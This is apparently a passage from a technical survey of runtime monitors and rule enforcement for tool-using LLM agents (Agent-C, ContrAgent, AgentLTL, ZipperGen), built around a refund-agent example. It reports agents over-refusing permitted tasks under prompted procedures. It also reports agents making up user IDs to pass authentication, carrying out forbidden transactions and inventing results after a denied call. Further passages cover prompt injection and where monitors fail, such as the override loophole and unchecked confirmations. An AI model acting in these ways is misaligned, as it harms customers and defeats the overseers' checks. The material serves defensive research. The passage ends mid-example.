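Unguarded agents did worse on the adversarial tasks. Claude followed the rules in 4 of the 17 retail tasks and carried out the forbidden transaction in 5. On the airline tasks, it followed the rules in 8 of 17 and did harm in 2. GPT-5 did harm in 3.9% of adversarial retail runs and 2.0% of airline runs. With Agent-C, neither model did any harm. This follows from their perfect conformance, because Kamath and colleagues count a run as harmful only if the agent also broke the policy.

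Newer models have since replaced both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They may break fewer rules without a monitor, so enforcement may benefit them less, although the theorems do not depend on the model.

### Open-weight models, AgentSpec and DynaGuard

Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two other guardrails on three sizes of Qwen3. They translated the benchmark policies into AgentSpec's rule language. DynaGuard's judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, read the policy in English and checked each tool call. The largest agent model, Qwen3-32B, had these results on the ordinary tasks:

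| Guardrail | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Agent-C had the highest utility in five of the six combinations of model size and domain. The exception is in this table, where AgentSpec did slightly better on airline tasks. AgentSpec's conformance is lower partly because its rules cannot refer to the shop's database the way Agent-C's can.

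DynaGuard raised conformance but cut retail utility well below the unguarded agent's. In the tea kettle conversation, it let the agent read the order without an identity check and then rejected many other calls. It may work better in the role tested in *DynaGuard* (2025), where the guard explains a violation and the other model rewrites its answer. A stronger judge might also do better on a long policy document. Kamath and colleagues did not run AgentSpec or DynaGuard with the closed models, on the grounds that neither guardrail can guarantee conformance. Their results therefore leave open whether a simpler guardrail would have been nearly as good with Claude or GPT-5.

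### What 100% conformance leaves out

The 100% figure measures conformance to the rules that Kamath and colleagues encoded. They measured it by analysing the finished trace, but Agent-C had already checked every call in that trace before releasing it. A perfect score is good evidence that the implementation works, but whether the agent followed the shop's written policy depends on how well the rules express it.

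In the PayPal case, the policy allows a refund to a gift card only if the customer already has that card, but the printed rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text `gift_card`. By itself, this condition would allow a refund to a gift card that isn't in the customer's account. The refund tool or another rule would have to block such a refund.

Customer consent is a bigger gap because Agent-C records tool calls, not conversation, and so cannot detect whether the customer has explicitly said yes. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed` only to record the customer's approval in the trace. The model decides when to call it, and if it does so without having asked the customer, the next cancellation still satisfies the rule. None of the adversarial tasks has the goal of skipping confirmation, so the zero harm rate is not evidence that Agent-C prevents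 this.

Concordat's keyword test was crude, but it checked the customer's own message. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* treats a trustworthy source for the recorded data as a prerequisite for any rule about an agent's history, and `action_confirmed` does not have one. The refund agent's approval is safer because `approve_refund` returns the supervisor's decision instead of the model's report of it. The confirmation button that Sikaroudi recommends would record the customer's decision in the same direct way.

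Some policies are hard to express as conditions on tool calls. *PROBE* (2026) describes a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies, 16 of which have purely deterministic checks. The other four, including explicit confirmation, needed a language model's judgement during training. τ-bench's policies also forbid made-up information and subjective recommendations, but an agent could include both in its messages without affecting Agent-C's conformance score.

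Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy text. With Qwen3-8B, these rules produced the same 100% conformance and 42.1% utility as the hand-written ones. However, the hand-written rule allows reading a customer's profile only if the search found that customer, while the model-written rule printed in the paper requires only that some search succeeded. The equal scores therefore do not show that the two sets of rules are equally strict.

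### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Agent-C on newer models. The closest comparison is *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two other open-weight models on the same retail and airline tasks. A language model checked each proposed action against the policy, and the agent could revise a rejected action. The reviewer intercepted non-compliant actions in up to 94% of episodes, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a rejection, they succeeded at most 21% of the time, and almost never on complex retail tasks.

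Agent-C's utility of 35% to 53% with Qwen3 looks far better, but the two experiments differ too much to compare directly. Sah and colleagues used different models and limited conversations to 15 or 30 turns. Their system also let the last proposal through after three failed attempts, whereas Agent-C never releases a rejected call. Many of the violations they recorded involved user IDs that the model had made up to get past authentication. Agent-C's hand-written profile rule blocks such IDs by requiring the ID to match the result of an earlier search.

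In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) caution that the finding of *The Verifier Tax* comes from a single study. They also conclude that runtime monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Agent-C's rules can span a whole session, but its theorems do not guarantee that the agent will finish the task.

Studies disagree about whether simpler checks raise task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that short Python conditions on arguments and database state can raise it by blocking wrong changes that the agent could not undo. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no statistically significant effect from similar checks on τ²-bench. Agent-C's gains of about three percentage points are small enough to be compatible with either result.

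## ContrAgent: contracts checked before each call

Agent-C lets a call through if some possible future satisfies all the rules, even when that future depends on someone other than the agent. ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026, separates what the agent may rely on from what the agent must do. It also checks every tool call before the call runs, but without controlling how the model generates text or running a solver at each call.

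Two of the three authors, Yifeng Xiao and Johnna Liu, are affiliated with Sponsio Labs. ContrAgent's code derives from the company's open-source runtime, Sponsio, and the company has announced a hosted service for that runtime. It therefore has a commercial interest in the results below.

### Assumptions and guarantees

An assume-guarantee contract specifies one component of a larger system. The assumption A describes how the component's environment behaves, and the guarantee G describes what the component does. *Pacti* (2023) gives the standard definition, under which a component implements the contract if it satisfies G whenever its environment satisfies A. In logic, this is A → G.

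Here the component is the agent, and the environment is everything else, including the customer, the tools, the supervisor and any other agents. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorization information. The guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. At any point in the session, the contract has one of three verdicts:

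| Verdict | Condition | On the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| idle | no continuation can satisfy the assumption | the service returned an error page instead of a limit |
| fail | the assumption can still hold, but no continuation can satisfy the guarantee | the agent requests more than the limit |
| active | neither of the above | the limit is valid and the agent has kept to it |

When a contract leaves the active state, ContrAgent reports the contract, the action involved and whether the assumption or the guarantee failed, so an operator knows whether to investigate the policy service or the agent first. But the monitor can only detect invalid information that it can test for. If the service returns a limit of $420 instead of $42, the result looks valid, and an agent that pays $400 still meets its guarantee.

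A failed assumption also releases the agent from the guarantee. ContrAgent can withhold the invalid result from the agent, but this does not undo what the tool has already done. For a payment limit, it seems safer to have no assumption, and Xiao and colleagues' main refund example has none. Their four benchmarks measure how well ContrAgent blocks or detects violations, not whether it correctly identifies the side at fault.

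Engineers also use these contracts to derive a whole system's specification from the specifications of its parts. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines this operation. It could be useful if another agent guaranteed what the refund agent assumes, but Xiao and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work.

### From a tool call to a verdict

ContrAgent writes assumptions and guarantees in LTLf, the temporal logic for finite traces. The basic conditions in a formula are predicates, which ordinary code evaluates on the current call and the session's history:

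| Predicate | True when | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Call(issue_refund) | the agent calls `issue_refund` | agent |
| Num(issue_refund, amount) ≤ 42 | the amount is at most 42 | agent |
| Cnt(issue_refund) ≤ 1 | the session has at most one such call, including the proposed one | agent |
| OutHas(approve_refund, "approved") | the tool's result contains this text | environment |

The refund rule needs `OutHas`, because `Call(approve_refund)` is true whatever the supervisor answers.

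Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) used such automata to monitor business processes, which also end after finitely many steps. The automaton for "no refund before approval" has three states: waiting, approved and violated. It starts in waiting and moves to approved if an approval comes first, or to violated if a refund does. At each event, the automaton receives only the truth values of the predicates. The counters stay outside it, so it remains finite even if a count can grow without limit.

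A state is accepting if the formula would hold for a session that ended there. A violation is permanent if the session can no longer reach an accepting state, as in the state "violated". The automaton for "every refund is followed by a notice" has no such state, because the session can always move between its two states, "nothing owed" (accepting) and "notice owed" (not accepting).

Because these automata can become very large, ContrAgent does not build them in full. Instead, it uses formula progression: like a trace-expression monitor, it rewrites the formula after each event into what the rest of the session still has to satisfy. With φ′ for what remains of φ after the event, the main rules are:

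- a predicate becomes true or false
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)).

In *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on about 8,000 pairs of formulas and traces, with a limit of three minutes each. Progression finished 18% more cases because the automata for large formulas took too long to build. Where both methods finished, the automata were about twice as fast. For a shop with a few short rules, either method should work.

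### A $50 refund and a missing notice

The guarantee in Xiao and colleagues' main example requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits the amount to $42. A second contract could require a notice after each refund. With short names for the predicates, the two guarantees are:

```
Payment = (¬issue U approved) ∧ Limit
Limit   = G(issue → amount ≤ 42)
Notice  = G(issue → F notify)
```

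Suppose the supervisor approves the refund, and the agent then asks for $50.

| Event | What remains of Payment | What remains of Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `approve_refund` returns "approved" | Limit | Notice | both active |
| the agent requests $50 | false | F notify ∧ Notice | Payment fails, and ContrAgent blocks the call |
| the agent requests $42 | Limit | F notify ∧ Notice | both active, and the refund goes through |
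| the session ends | satisfied | F notify is unmet | Notice fails |

After blocking the $50 request, ContrAgent restores both formulas to their state in the row above, so the rejected attempt doesn't block the $42 request or require a notice from the agent. The model receives an error message with the contract's identifier, a short explanation and, where possible, what to do next.

`Notice` is settled only when the session ends. Just before that, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any required actions it hasn't taken. Under a stricter guarantee, G(issue → X notify), ContrAgent accepts only the notice as the next action after a refund. Even then, the agent can stop without sending it, like the seller in Schneider's example.

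`Payment` lacks the clause "or the agent never issues a refund", so a session also ends in fail when the supervisor refuses. Xiao and colleagues include that clause in a similar rule elsewhere.

In ContrAgent, a language model helps build the contract libraries. The model drafts a formula with placeholders, a program replaces the placeholders with predicates, and a person reviews a translation back into English. The review has to be careful, because a formula can be weaker than the rule it is meant to express. One of the paper's rules is worded to require a new confirmation before the agent sends anything after reading untrusted content, but the printed formula requires only one confirmation before the first send. The agent may then read more untrusted content and send again without asking.

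### Conflicts between contracts

When several teams write contracts, some may be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a library contains these three guarantees:

1. Every session includes a written summary for the customer.
2. The agent sends no summary before a supervisor signs off.
3. The agent never asks a supervisor to sign off.

A session can satisfy any two of these rules, but not all three. Such a set is a minimal unsatisfiable core, because removing any one rule makes the rest satisfiable. ContrAgent first tests whether all assumptions and guarantees in the library can hold together. If they cannot, it lists every minimal core, since repairing one conflict may leave others. It ignores cores whose assumptions contradict each other, because those contracts never apply at the same time.

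The search uses a method from *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2024). The method looks for sets of rules that no trace up to a certain length satisfies, then checks whether a longer trace would satisfy them. For numerical conditions, ContrAgent adds facts such as "a count of at most 5 cannot exceed 7".

This search finds only conflicts that arise in every session. Suppose one contract forbids notices after a customer opts out of messages, while `Notice` requires one after each refund. A session with no opt-out can satisfy both, so the search finds no conflict. But if a customer opts out and the agent then requests a refund, the two contracts can no longer both hold. ContrAgent allows the refund because it checks contracts separately, and each is still satisfiable on its own. It must then block the notice, so `Notice` fails at the end.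 Agent-C, which tests all its rules together at every call, would reject the refund. A designer could find this conflict in advance by adding the scenario "an opt-out, then a refund" to the search.

Combining the two rules in one contract would not necessarily help. After the refund, the formula would contain G ¬notify ∧ F notify. No trace can satisfy both parts, but ContrAgent reports a permanent violation only when the formula simplifies to false. Winkler and colleagues avoid this delay by testing at each event whether the remaining formula is satisfiable.

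### SOPBench: written procedures with up to 17 rules

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on *SOPBench* (2025), a benchmark with 167 tools and over 900 test cases across seven customer-service domains, such as banking and healthcare. Each task asks for an action that a standard operating procedure (SOP) either permits or forbids. In *AgentOrca*, the benchmark's first version, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain that rules can require one condition, all or any of several conditions, or a sequence of checks. A program that enforces the same rules determines the correct result.

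The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks per domain, with three trials. In the table, the first number is success, the percentage of permitted tasks completed, and the second is safety, the percentage of forbidden tasks blocked.

| Setup | All tasks | Tasks with 1–2 rules | Tasks with 10 or more rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| no procedure | 91 / 32 | 93 / 79 | 100 / 0 |
| procedure in the prompt | 64 / 94 | 87 / 100 | 18 / 84 |
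| second model judges each call | 24 / 98 | 68 / 100 | 6 / 96 |
| ContrAgent | 90 / 98 | 78 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

The unguarded agent never received the procedure, so the 32% does not measure disobedience. With the procedure in its prompt, the agent refused many permitted requests, and it did so more often as the number of rules grew. The judge refused even more. For tasks with one or two rules, though, the prompt alone gave perfect safety and higher success than ContrAgent. The groups of tasks with different numbers of rules also contain different mixes of domains, so the number of rules may not explain the whole trend.

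ContrAgent's 98% safety is less surprising given that Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from the benchmark's structured rules, which the scoring program also uses. The 90% success rate is more informative, because it means blocking calls rarely prevented the agent from completing a permitted task. In healthcare, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after ContrAgent blocked a call.

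The prompted agent might also do better with a clearer prompt. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, rewrote SOPBench procedures as pseudo-code, which improved results by up to 16 points where the official prose versions worked poorly. Xiao and colleagues also didn't report results for ContrAgent combined with the procedure in the prompt, which a shop would probably use.

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%. ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98% with the same contracts, but its success rate fell from 90% to 68%, since the monitor can block rule violations but can't help a weak agent finish the task.

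ContrAgent did less well in a further test on recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. It caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs, and only 55% of the 95 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with 98% safety in the live test. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, and at most 4.5% for any model. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the contract library, since correcting the most influential predicate raised detection by only 0.3 points. The difference from the live result may also come from the agents' prompts, because agents that have read the procedure probably make subtler mistakes than agents that have not. The benchmark also counts a skipped check as a failure even when the final action was allowed.

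### AgentDojo: replayed prompt injections

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads, such as an email. *AgentDojo* (2024) tests this with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's four simulated settings: office work, banking, travel and team chat. Code checks the final state to determine whether the attack succeeded, for example whether money moved.

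ContrAgent's main rule here checks the target of an action, such as the recipient of a payment. It blocks the call if the target appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's request, and is not in the task's set of legitimate targets. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from 22 models and checked each call until one was blocked. When a call was blocked, they counted the attack as stopped and the task as failed, without simulating what the agent would have done next.

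Across all models, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the rule wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless activity. No component had to identify the injected text as an attack. However, the legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a real operator would have to get them elsewhere. A second library reduced attack success to 1.7%, but this result does not predict performance on new attacks because Xiao and colleagues derived the library's rules from the same attacks. They describe the result as an in-sample diagnostic.

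Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, while others made it write something harmful in its reply. The remaining 18% used tool calls with only legitimate argument values.

On GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced attack success from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed 71.8% of the tasks that contained no injection. A defense that uses a language model to narrow the list of tools lowered attack success further, to 6.8%, with the same task completion, but it takes about half a second per call, while ContrAgent takes a fraction of a millisecond.

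AgentDojo treats the user's request as trustworthy. A refund agent can't assume this, so it would need a different rule. In the PayPal case from Kamath and colleagues, the customer asked for the forbidden account directly, so a rule that checks where the target came from would have allowed it.

### Judging recorded runs

The same contracts can score a finished trace. *R-Judge* (2024) tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behaviour in records of agents' interactions. ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records among R-Judge's 571, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Its combined score (F1) was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for humans. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model with a memory of earlier cases, scored higher. Xiao and colleagues wrote the contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, so they may fit these records better than others. ContrAgent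 missed cases that depended on the meaning of the text rather than on the order or arguments of calls.

Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 τ²-bench conversations against 37 policy rules that can be checked using only tool names, arguments and call order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. On every task, however, at least one of the four attempts failed or broke a rule.

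Almost all of that gap in retail comes from one minor rule. The policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude broke this rule in 97% to 99% of its passing conversations. *Willful Disobedience* found that the same behavior accounted for 449 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 723 recorded violations. When this rule is excluded, Claude 3.7 completed 59% of retail tasks correctly and compliantly in all four attempts, almost the same as its outcome score of 59.6%. The gap remained larger for airline tasks (26%, against an outcome score of 36%) and telecommunications tasks (19% against 25%). Other models made potentially more serious mistakes. In telecommunications, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its passing conversations.

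## AgentLTL: what different responses to a violation do

ContrAgent blocks a forbidden call, returns an error message and lets the agent try again. A monitor could also end the run after repeated violations, or let the call through if the agent repeats it. An experiment published with AgentLTL, a rule language from 2026, compares such responses on seven models. The same rules can also score a finished run, and developers can use the score to train a model.

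### Rules about every order in the trace

AgentLTL is a form of first-order temporal logic, in which rules can contain variables with the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("for some"). The variables take their values from a list that a developer's function extracts from the trace, such as the files an agent has opened or the records a search returned. A rule for refunds could be

∀o ∈ RefundOrders. (¬Pays(o) W Approves(o))

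`RefundOrders` lists the order numbers in all `issue_refund` calls so far, including the proposed one. W is "weak until", which, unlike U, does not require that the approval ever happen. `Pays` and `Approves` are user-defined predicates, written as ordinary code that examines the current call. AgentLTL's built-in `Before` would not work here because it compares only the first call to each tool, so one approval would cover every later refund.

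Suppose the supervisor approves order 501 but not order 502. The agent pays order 501 and then requests a payment for order 502. The list is now [501, 502], so the monitor expands the rule into one formula per order. The formula for 502 fails, and the monitor can block the payment. Agent-C can express this rule too. Quantifiers are more useful when the values come from tool results, as in "the agent checks the return deadline of every order that the search found".

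A ∀ rule is automatically true when its list is empty. If the function looks for an argument called `order` but the tool's argument is named `order_id`, the list stays empty and every refund passes. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, written in the proof language Lean, with a safer default. It denies any call that no rule permits, and any call for which the data needed to judge it is missing or malformed.

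### Which rules can block a call

AgentLTL enforces a rule during the run only if some prefix of a run can violate it permanently. Such a violation corresponds to the verdict "violated" in the three-valued scheme of Bauer and colleagues, which *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) also uses to monitor language models. The refund rule above, a ban on a tool and a limit on the number of calls all meet this condition. For a rule such as "the agent sends a notice at some point", AgentLTL has to wait until the run ends to check it.

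A monitor that can detect a violation cannot always prevent it, as with Schneider's time limits. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), whether the enforcer can prevent a violation depends on which events it can suppress and which it can cause.

### Six layers and one score

AgentLTL's benchmark has 12 templates for arithmetic procedures with loops and branches. The tools have uninformative names and simple definitions, such as `tool_c(x)` = 3x + 1. The correct sequence of calls is known for each task, so a program can generate the rules from it. The rules are grouped into six layers with different weights. The table applies these layers to a refund agent that verified the customer and proposed the refund correctly, but paid it before the supervisor approved.

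| Layer | Example for refunds | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Branch | pays the claim and does not reject it | 2 | pass |
| 2. Arguments from the prompt | verifies the email address in the request | 1.5 | pass |
| 3. Whole sequence | makes all calls in the prescribed order | 4 | fail |
| 4. Pairs of calls | gets the approval before paying | 3 | fail |
| 5. Number of calls | pays exactly once | 3 | pass |
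| 6. Exact arguments | pays the amount it should have calculated | 1 | pass |

The compliance score is the weight of the rules that passed divided by the weight of all rules. With one rule per layer, the score is 7.5 / 14.5 ≈ 0.52.

If the agent had waited for the approval but paid the wrong amount, only layer 6 would fail, and the score would be 13.5 / 14.5 ≈ 0.93. Layer 6's low weight makes sense in the benchmark, where one early arithmetic error makes many later arguments wrong. A shop would need different weights, and for payments it should probably check the result for each rule rather than an average.

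### Block-and-warn and soft-block

Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings. With no intervention, every call ran. Under block-and-warn, the monitor withheld a forbidden call and returned a warning, but it treated an identical next call as a deliberate override and let it through. Under soft-block, the agent received an error message and could correct itself, but the run ended after a set number of blocked attempts. The table gives the average compliance score, then the share of correct answers.

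| Model | No intervention | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 / 33% | 0.72 / 30% | 0.62 / 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 / 51% | 0.96 / 91% | 0.88 / 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 / 43% | 0.83 / 40% | 0.80 / 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 / 56% | 0.87 / 79% | 0.53 / 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 / 99% | 0.90 / 84% | 0.94 / 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 / 94% | 0.82 / 71% | 0.74 / 64% |
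| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 / 83% | 0.89 / 77% | 0.72 / 60% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models but raised the share of correct answers for only two, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Soft-block gave the lowest compliance for three models and the fewest correct answers for five.

Without intervention, the models failed most often on the two ordering layers, and the layer for pairs of calls by itself accounted for 55% to 77% of the lost score. The models made all calls in the prescribed order in only 11% to 69% of cases. Warnings improved the ordering because agents usually responded to them, doing something other than repeating the call after about 98% of warnings. Under block-and-warn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about six more calls per run, and its pass rate for the whole sequence rose from 12% to 76%.

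Soft-block often ended the run before the agent could recover. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the correct branch 65% of the time without intervention and 21% under soft-block, because many runs stopped before reaching the branch. Outside a benchmark, stopping can also harm customers, for example if the run ends after the agent sends a payment but before it sends the notice explaining it.

Block-and-warn made strong models less accurate, which is harder to explain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the whole sequence much more often (66%, up from 15%) but gave the right answer much less often. The benchmark's tools always return the same output for the same input, so calls made in the wrong order can still produce a correct answer. Blocking them may only have disrupted a working calculation.

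The monitor may also have blocked some correct calls. The published rules in layers 2 and 3 require only that certain calls occur at some point, possibly with other calls in between. An unfinished run can always still satisfy such a rule, so the monitor should not have reported violations in either layer until the run ended. Yet these layers produced 92% of the warnings, which suggests that the checks during the run were stricter than the published rules.

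The override makes block-and-warn unsuitable for payments, because an agent could issue an unapproved refund by making the call twice. A repeated call is also weak evidence that the agent made a deliberate decision. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) removed the failed tool call from the conversation and described the error in the user's earlier message. Llama-3.1-8B then kept calling tools after errors it could not fix, and adding "Do not call any tool again" made no difference in 60 trials. When the instruction came in a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 trials.

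### Explaining the denial

Sankar and colleagues tested whether a better explanation of a denial helps when the agent cannot override it. They ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench's customer-service tasks. In one setting, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In the other, it also learned which rule the call had violated and got a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

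| | No monitor | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out correctly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Explanations reduced repeated attempts and helped agents recover more often (p = 0.02), but over 90% of denied actions never went through. Some of these, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, were rightly blocked. The difference in task success between denials with explanations and bare denials could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The largest model did worse with explanations, but in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare denials, it received no denials in the explanation setting. Most of that difference therefore came from random variation between runs.

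A monitor could also suggest a corrected call. Of the 1,613 policy denials, 252 were due to argument values. For 88 of these, Lean found a changed call and proved that the policy allowed it, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the changed call sent the refund to the original payment method, which is also the correction the PayPal case needed. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recorded conversations, so it is not yet known whether agents would use the suggestions. The customer should also agree to a changed refund call before it runs.

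Alamdari and colleagues use a monitor that intervenes before a violation happens. It samples possible next outputs to estimate the risk of a violation. If the risk is too high, it can resample, add the unmet part of the formula to the prompt, or switch to a safer model. They report significantly fewer violations with little loss in task performance. But sampling requires extra model calls, and a rule about a single tool call can be checked exactly without sampling after the call is complete.

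### Training on the compliance score

AgentLTL's developers also used the score to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. For each of 300 practice tasks, the model generated 16 attempts, and a reinforcement-learning method made the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward was

R = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × correctness + 0.25 × e^(−d),

where d is the number of edits needed to turn the agent's sequence of calls into the correct one, with half an edit for a correct tool with wrong arguments.

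| Test set | Tasks | Correct answers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patterns left out of training | 39 | 8% → 46% | 0.63 → 0.80 |
| Familiar patterns with new tool names | 39 | 23% → 62% | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13% → 57% | 0.56 → 0.78 |

The first row is the main evidence that the model learned more than the practice patterns. Its correct answers rose from 3 to 18, a gain of 38 percentage points, and its compliance rose by 17.5 points. The two omitted patterns were a simple loop and a simple branch, and the training tasks contained similar parts in other combinations. The second row shows that the model did not depend on the tools' names, although the arithmetic behind the tools was the same.

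One template in the full benchmark is a stronger test because it uses two tools and a graph search that never appeared in training. Correct answers on this template rose from 13% to 47%, but this result comes from only 30 runs. Training also made the model worse at some tasks. On a small nested loop, its correct answers fell from 6 out of 7 to 1, and it never solved the benchmark's tasks that combine nested loops with branches.

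These results don't isolate the effect of the compliance score, because they compare the trained model with the untrained one, not with a model trained on correct answers alone, and the reward also included similarity to the correct sequence. Some of the gain may come from learning to write well-formed calls and answers. The tasks also include no customers who push back and no conflict between finishing the task and following the rules. A refund agent trained this way would still need a monitor, since a compliance score of 0.80 leaves many violations.

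### Checking answers against tool results

An agent can follow every rule about tool calls and still make up its answer. AgentLTL can check for this with another ∀ rule, which requires every file, function or other code name in the final answer to appear in a file that the agent read. Its developers tested the rule on three models by asking them where functions or classes were defined in 16 Python projects.

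With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B each answered about half the questions correctly, but none of those correct answers passed the check. The developers suggest that the models relied on what they had memorized. That may be partly true, but all three models together did better on obscure projects (52% correct) than on famous ones (24%), though the famous projects are also larger. The rule is also very strict with long answers. One answer failed because 23 of its 76 names did not appear in files the agent had read.

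A stricter prompt told the models to use only what they had read and otherwise say they didn't know. More answers then passed, but 92% of Qwen3.5-397B's passing answers were refusals, which contain no names to check. The rule can also pass a wrong answer if the agent opened the wrong file and then named it.

A second language model judged the same answers and agreed with the rule 77.6% of the time. This is weak support for either method, because both rejected most answers. The rule accepted 20.9% and the judge 6.4%, and two unrelated methods with these rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.09. The percentages also imply that the rule rejected more than half of the answers the judge accepted, which contradicts the developers' conclusion that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient.

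Grounding also matters after a denial, when an agent may invent the result it could not get. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent tasks that required data from a service that refused access. In 5 of 12 runs, the agent wrote a file of made-up results. When a new user message said that retrying would not help and told the agent to inform the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. The sample is small, but a refund agent could similarly tell a customer that a blocked payment had gone through. A grounding rule would be simpler there than for code, because it could check that any payment reference in a message to the customer matches one that `issue_refund` returned. But the message "your refund is on its way" would pass because it contains no reference, so the shop should generate the notice from the payment result instead of letting the model write it.

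## ZipperGen and XFlow: several agents under one written workflow

Agent-C, ContrAgent and AgentLTL each check the tool calls of one agent, which arrive one after another. Suppose the shop instead divides refunds among a support agent who talks to the customer, a human supervisor who decides, and a payment agent who pays, all working at the same time. Each participant knows only what it has done and what it has learned from the others' messages. ZipperGen and XFlow start from one written workflow for all the participants. ZipperGen turns it into a separate program for each participant, which fixes the order of messages. XFlow keeps a shared state and controls which values enter it.

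### What goes wrong when agents run at the same time

A message takes time to arrive. If the supervisor revokes an approval, the payment agent may pay before the revocation reaches it.

Participants can also deadlock, waiting for each other forever. For example, the payment agent might wait for the supervisor's approval before checking the customer's account, while the supervisor waits for that check before approving.

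A participant may also not know which branch of the workflow another has chosen. If the supervisor refuses a refund and tells only the support agent, the payment agent cannot tell a refusal from a slow decision and keeps waiting.

Such errors depend on timing, so a workflow can pass many tests and still fail when one model happens to answer faster than usual.

### From one global protocol to local programs

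A message sequence chart shows who sent what to whom in one run. Each participant has a vertical line, called a lifeline, with its events in order from top to bottom, and arrows between the lifelines show the messages. One event must come before another only if a path leads from the first to the second, down the lifelines and along the arrows. If no path connects them, they may happen in either order. The notation is an International Telecommunication Union standard. A workflow with choices or loops corresponds to a set of charts, one for each possible run.

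Multiparty session types describe the same kind of conversation as a single global type, which covers all the runs at once. In both traditions, projection derives each participant's part from the global description. Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026), in *Pact*, illustrate it with a buyer and a bookseller:

| Global protocol | Buyer's program | Seller's program |
|---|---|---|
| the buyer sends a title | send the title | receive the title |
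| the seller sends a price | receive the price | look up the price and send it |
| the buyer compares the price with a budget and announces the choice | compare, then send yes or no | receive yes or no |
| if yes, they exchange book and money | if yes, receive the book and pay | if yes, send the book and receive the money |

Every send in one program has a matching receive in the other, so neither side waits for a message that will never come. The third row is necessary because the seller doesn't know the buyer's budget.

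Now suppose a warehouse should pack the book if the buyer accepts, but the global protocol contains no message to the warehouse about the choice. Standard projections for multiparty session types reject such a protocol because they require a participant not involved in a choice to behave consistently in all its branches. Whoever wrote the protocol then has to find and add the missing message.

### ZipperGen's review workflow

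ZipperGen adds these messages automatically. It is a Python framework that Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) present in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. Their first example has four participants, and in slightly shortened notation it looks like this:

```
act Planner: plan, needs_review = make_plan(task)
if needs_review @ Planner:
    Planner → Reviewer: plan
    act Reviewer: critique = review(plan)
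    Reviewer → Orchestrator: critique
else:
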